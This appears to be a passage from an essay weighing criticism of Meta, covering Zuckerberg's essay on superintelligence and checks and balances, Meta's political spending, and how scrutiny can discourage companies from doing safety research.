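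Marc Berkman, who runs the Organization for Social Media Safety, replied that Meta had acted because of public pressure rather than concern. That is hard to establish for every item, but the timing often fits. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025), two months after Reuters published the chatbot rules. Meta's motive does not change how well a control works, but a measure adopted under threat is weak evidence of what the company will do without pressure.

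Settling without admitting wrongdoing doesn't help Meta's case much. Companies commonly settle on those terms, and by settling Meta avoided a verdict that might have gone either way. Meta also sometimes responds to accusations that nobody made. In 2025 the former employee Sarah Wynn-Williams told the Senate that, under pressure from China, Meta had deleted the account of a Chinese dissident, who was living in the United States. The company called her testimony "divorced from reality" and said it did not operate its services in China, according to Fortune (2025).

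Zuckerberg offers a better defence in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which implies that nobody should have to trust Meta. He argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want different things. He would give each person AI agents that pursue that person's goals, so that people, companies and governments keep one another in check. He writes that the courts would become unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than today if everyone had one. He says it should not be up to him "or anyone else" alone to decide how to deploy superintelligence. Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. He also proposes that AI companies give the government early versions of new models so that it can fix weak points in critical systems.

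A critic of Meta can accept much of this. Matt Lane, of the campaign group Fight for the Future, finds Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch" even at his best, but agrees with him that open-source AI is important. Bernoff is less careful in *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”*. He observes that companies that are behind always argue for open standards, because these erode the leaders' advantage. This may well explain why Zuckerberg favours openness, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about how openness affects safety.

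Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, criticises Zuckerberg's plan as well as his motives. It objects that he never explains how to handle an irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. It also notes that he once promoted Facebook with a similar promise of empowerment.

Critics can fairly compare the essay with Meta's social media record, because Zuckerberg himself offers the company's history as a reason for confidence. He writes that its mission since its founding has been about "putting power in people's hands", but PPC Land found that in more than 6,500 words he never mentions Facebook, Instagram or advertising.

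The record also undermines one step in his reasoning. He argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, Meta "will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Billions of people adopted Facebook and Instagram, but many teenage girls kept using Instagram while telling Meta's researchers that it made them feel worse about their bodies. Popularity therefore doesn't prove that a product serves its users' interests, even if Meta's leaders have good intentions.

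Zuckerberg's position on delay also fits the record. He warns that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk, though he allows that more time may be safer when the lead is longer. Meta's political spending makes the talk of checks and balances less convincing. Platformer reports that the company planned to spend $65 million in 2026 through political committees that fight state regulation of AI. Independent directors could be a real check on Zuckerberg, but he holds most of the votes, and the essay mentions nothing that would stop him from dismissing them.

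### How criticism can discourage research

Critics can quote Meta's studies only because Meta did them. Suppose 13 percent of young teenagers receive unwanted sexual advances each week on each of two apps, but only one of the companies runs a survey and finds out. A journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer can use the survey against that company but has nothing comparable on the other, which looks safer although it is just as dangerous and less likely to improve.

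Most of the critics don't mean to spare Meta's rivals. Hawley blamed "many tech corporations", and in *I had a front-row seat to the social media revolution*, Evins (2025), who worked on global affairs at both Twitter and Meta, sees the same mistakes across AI. But the evidence is weighted toward Meta, and companies notice when this puts them at a disadvantage. Zuckerberg did in 2021, when he remarked that Apple didn't seem to study such harms.

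In written answers to the Senate, Jason Sattizahn, the former researcher who testified about virtual reality, said Meta's lawyers often told him that a study could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know about the data, or that he had to change it to collect "less incriminating data" (Sattizahn, 2025). He also wrote that lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he published at Meta after Haugen's disclosures. This is one man's account, and Meta has called his claims nonsense. If he is right, one result of the leak was that Meta's staff could no longer write as frankly as they had in the documents Haugen copied.

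Critics shouldn't ignore damaging research for this reason. A company that finds a danger and hides it has done something wrong. But it is a mistake to treat a company that never looked as innocent, and Markey doesn't make it. He pointed out that Meta had ignored his question about research on chatbots and children, concluded that it was either hiding results or not doing the research, and criticised both. Even so, demands for documents burden companies that did research more than those that didn't. Hawley asked Meta for every evaluation of its chatbots' effects on children and every study it had suppressed or dropped, a request that a company with no such research could have answered in a sentence.

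Disclosure duties are the usual answer. Haugen wants regulators to require more openness about how algorithms work and what they produce, as The Logic reported, and EPIC wants published risk assessments. A law that only made companies publish whatever research they had would make the problem worse, because each new study would become a public liability. Requiring every large company to take the same measurements would largely solve it. If Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat all had to ask teenagers the same question about unwanted advances every quarter and publish the answers, Meta would lose nothing by asking, and its lawyers could not cancel the survey.

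Companies would still have a reason to avoid research the law did not require, which often uncovers new dangers. Letting outside scientists run their own studies would help. Haugen told Sullivan in *Debugger* that only the platforms can really do causal research on their effects, and she expected "very similar conversations" about large language models.

Meta's report on Muse Spark gave more detail about test results than California law requires, and several of those results reflect badly on the model. Critics are right to ask about them. But if they press Meta harder than developers that publish much less, Meta's next report may well be shorter.
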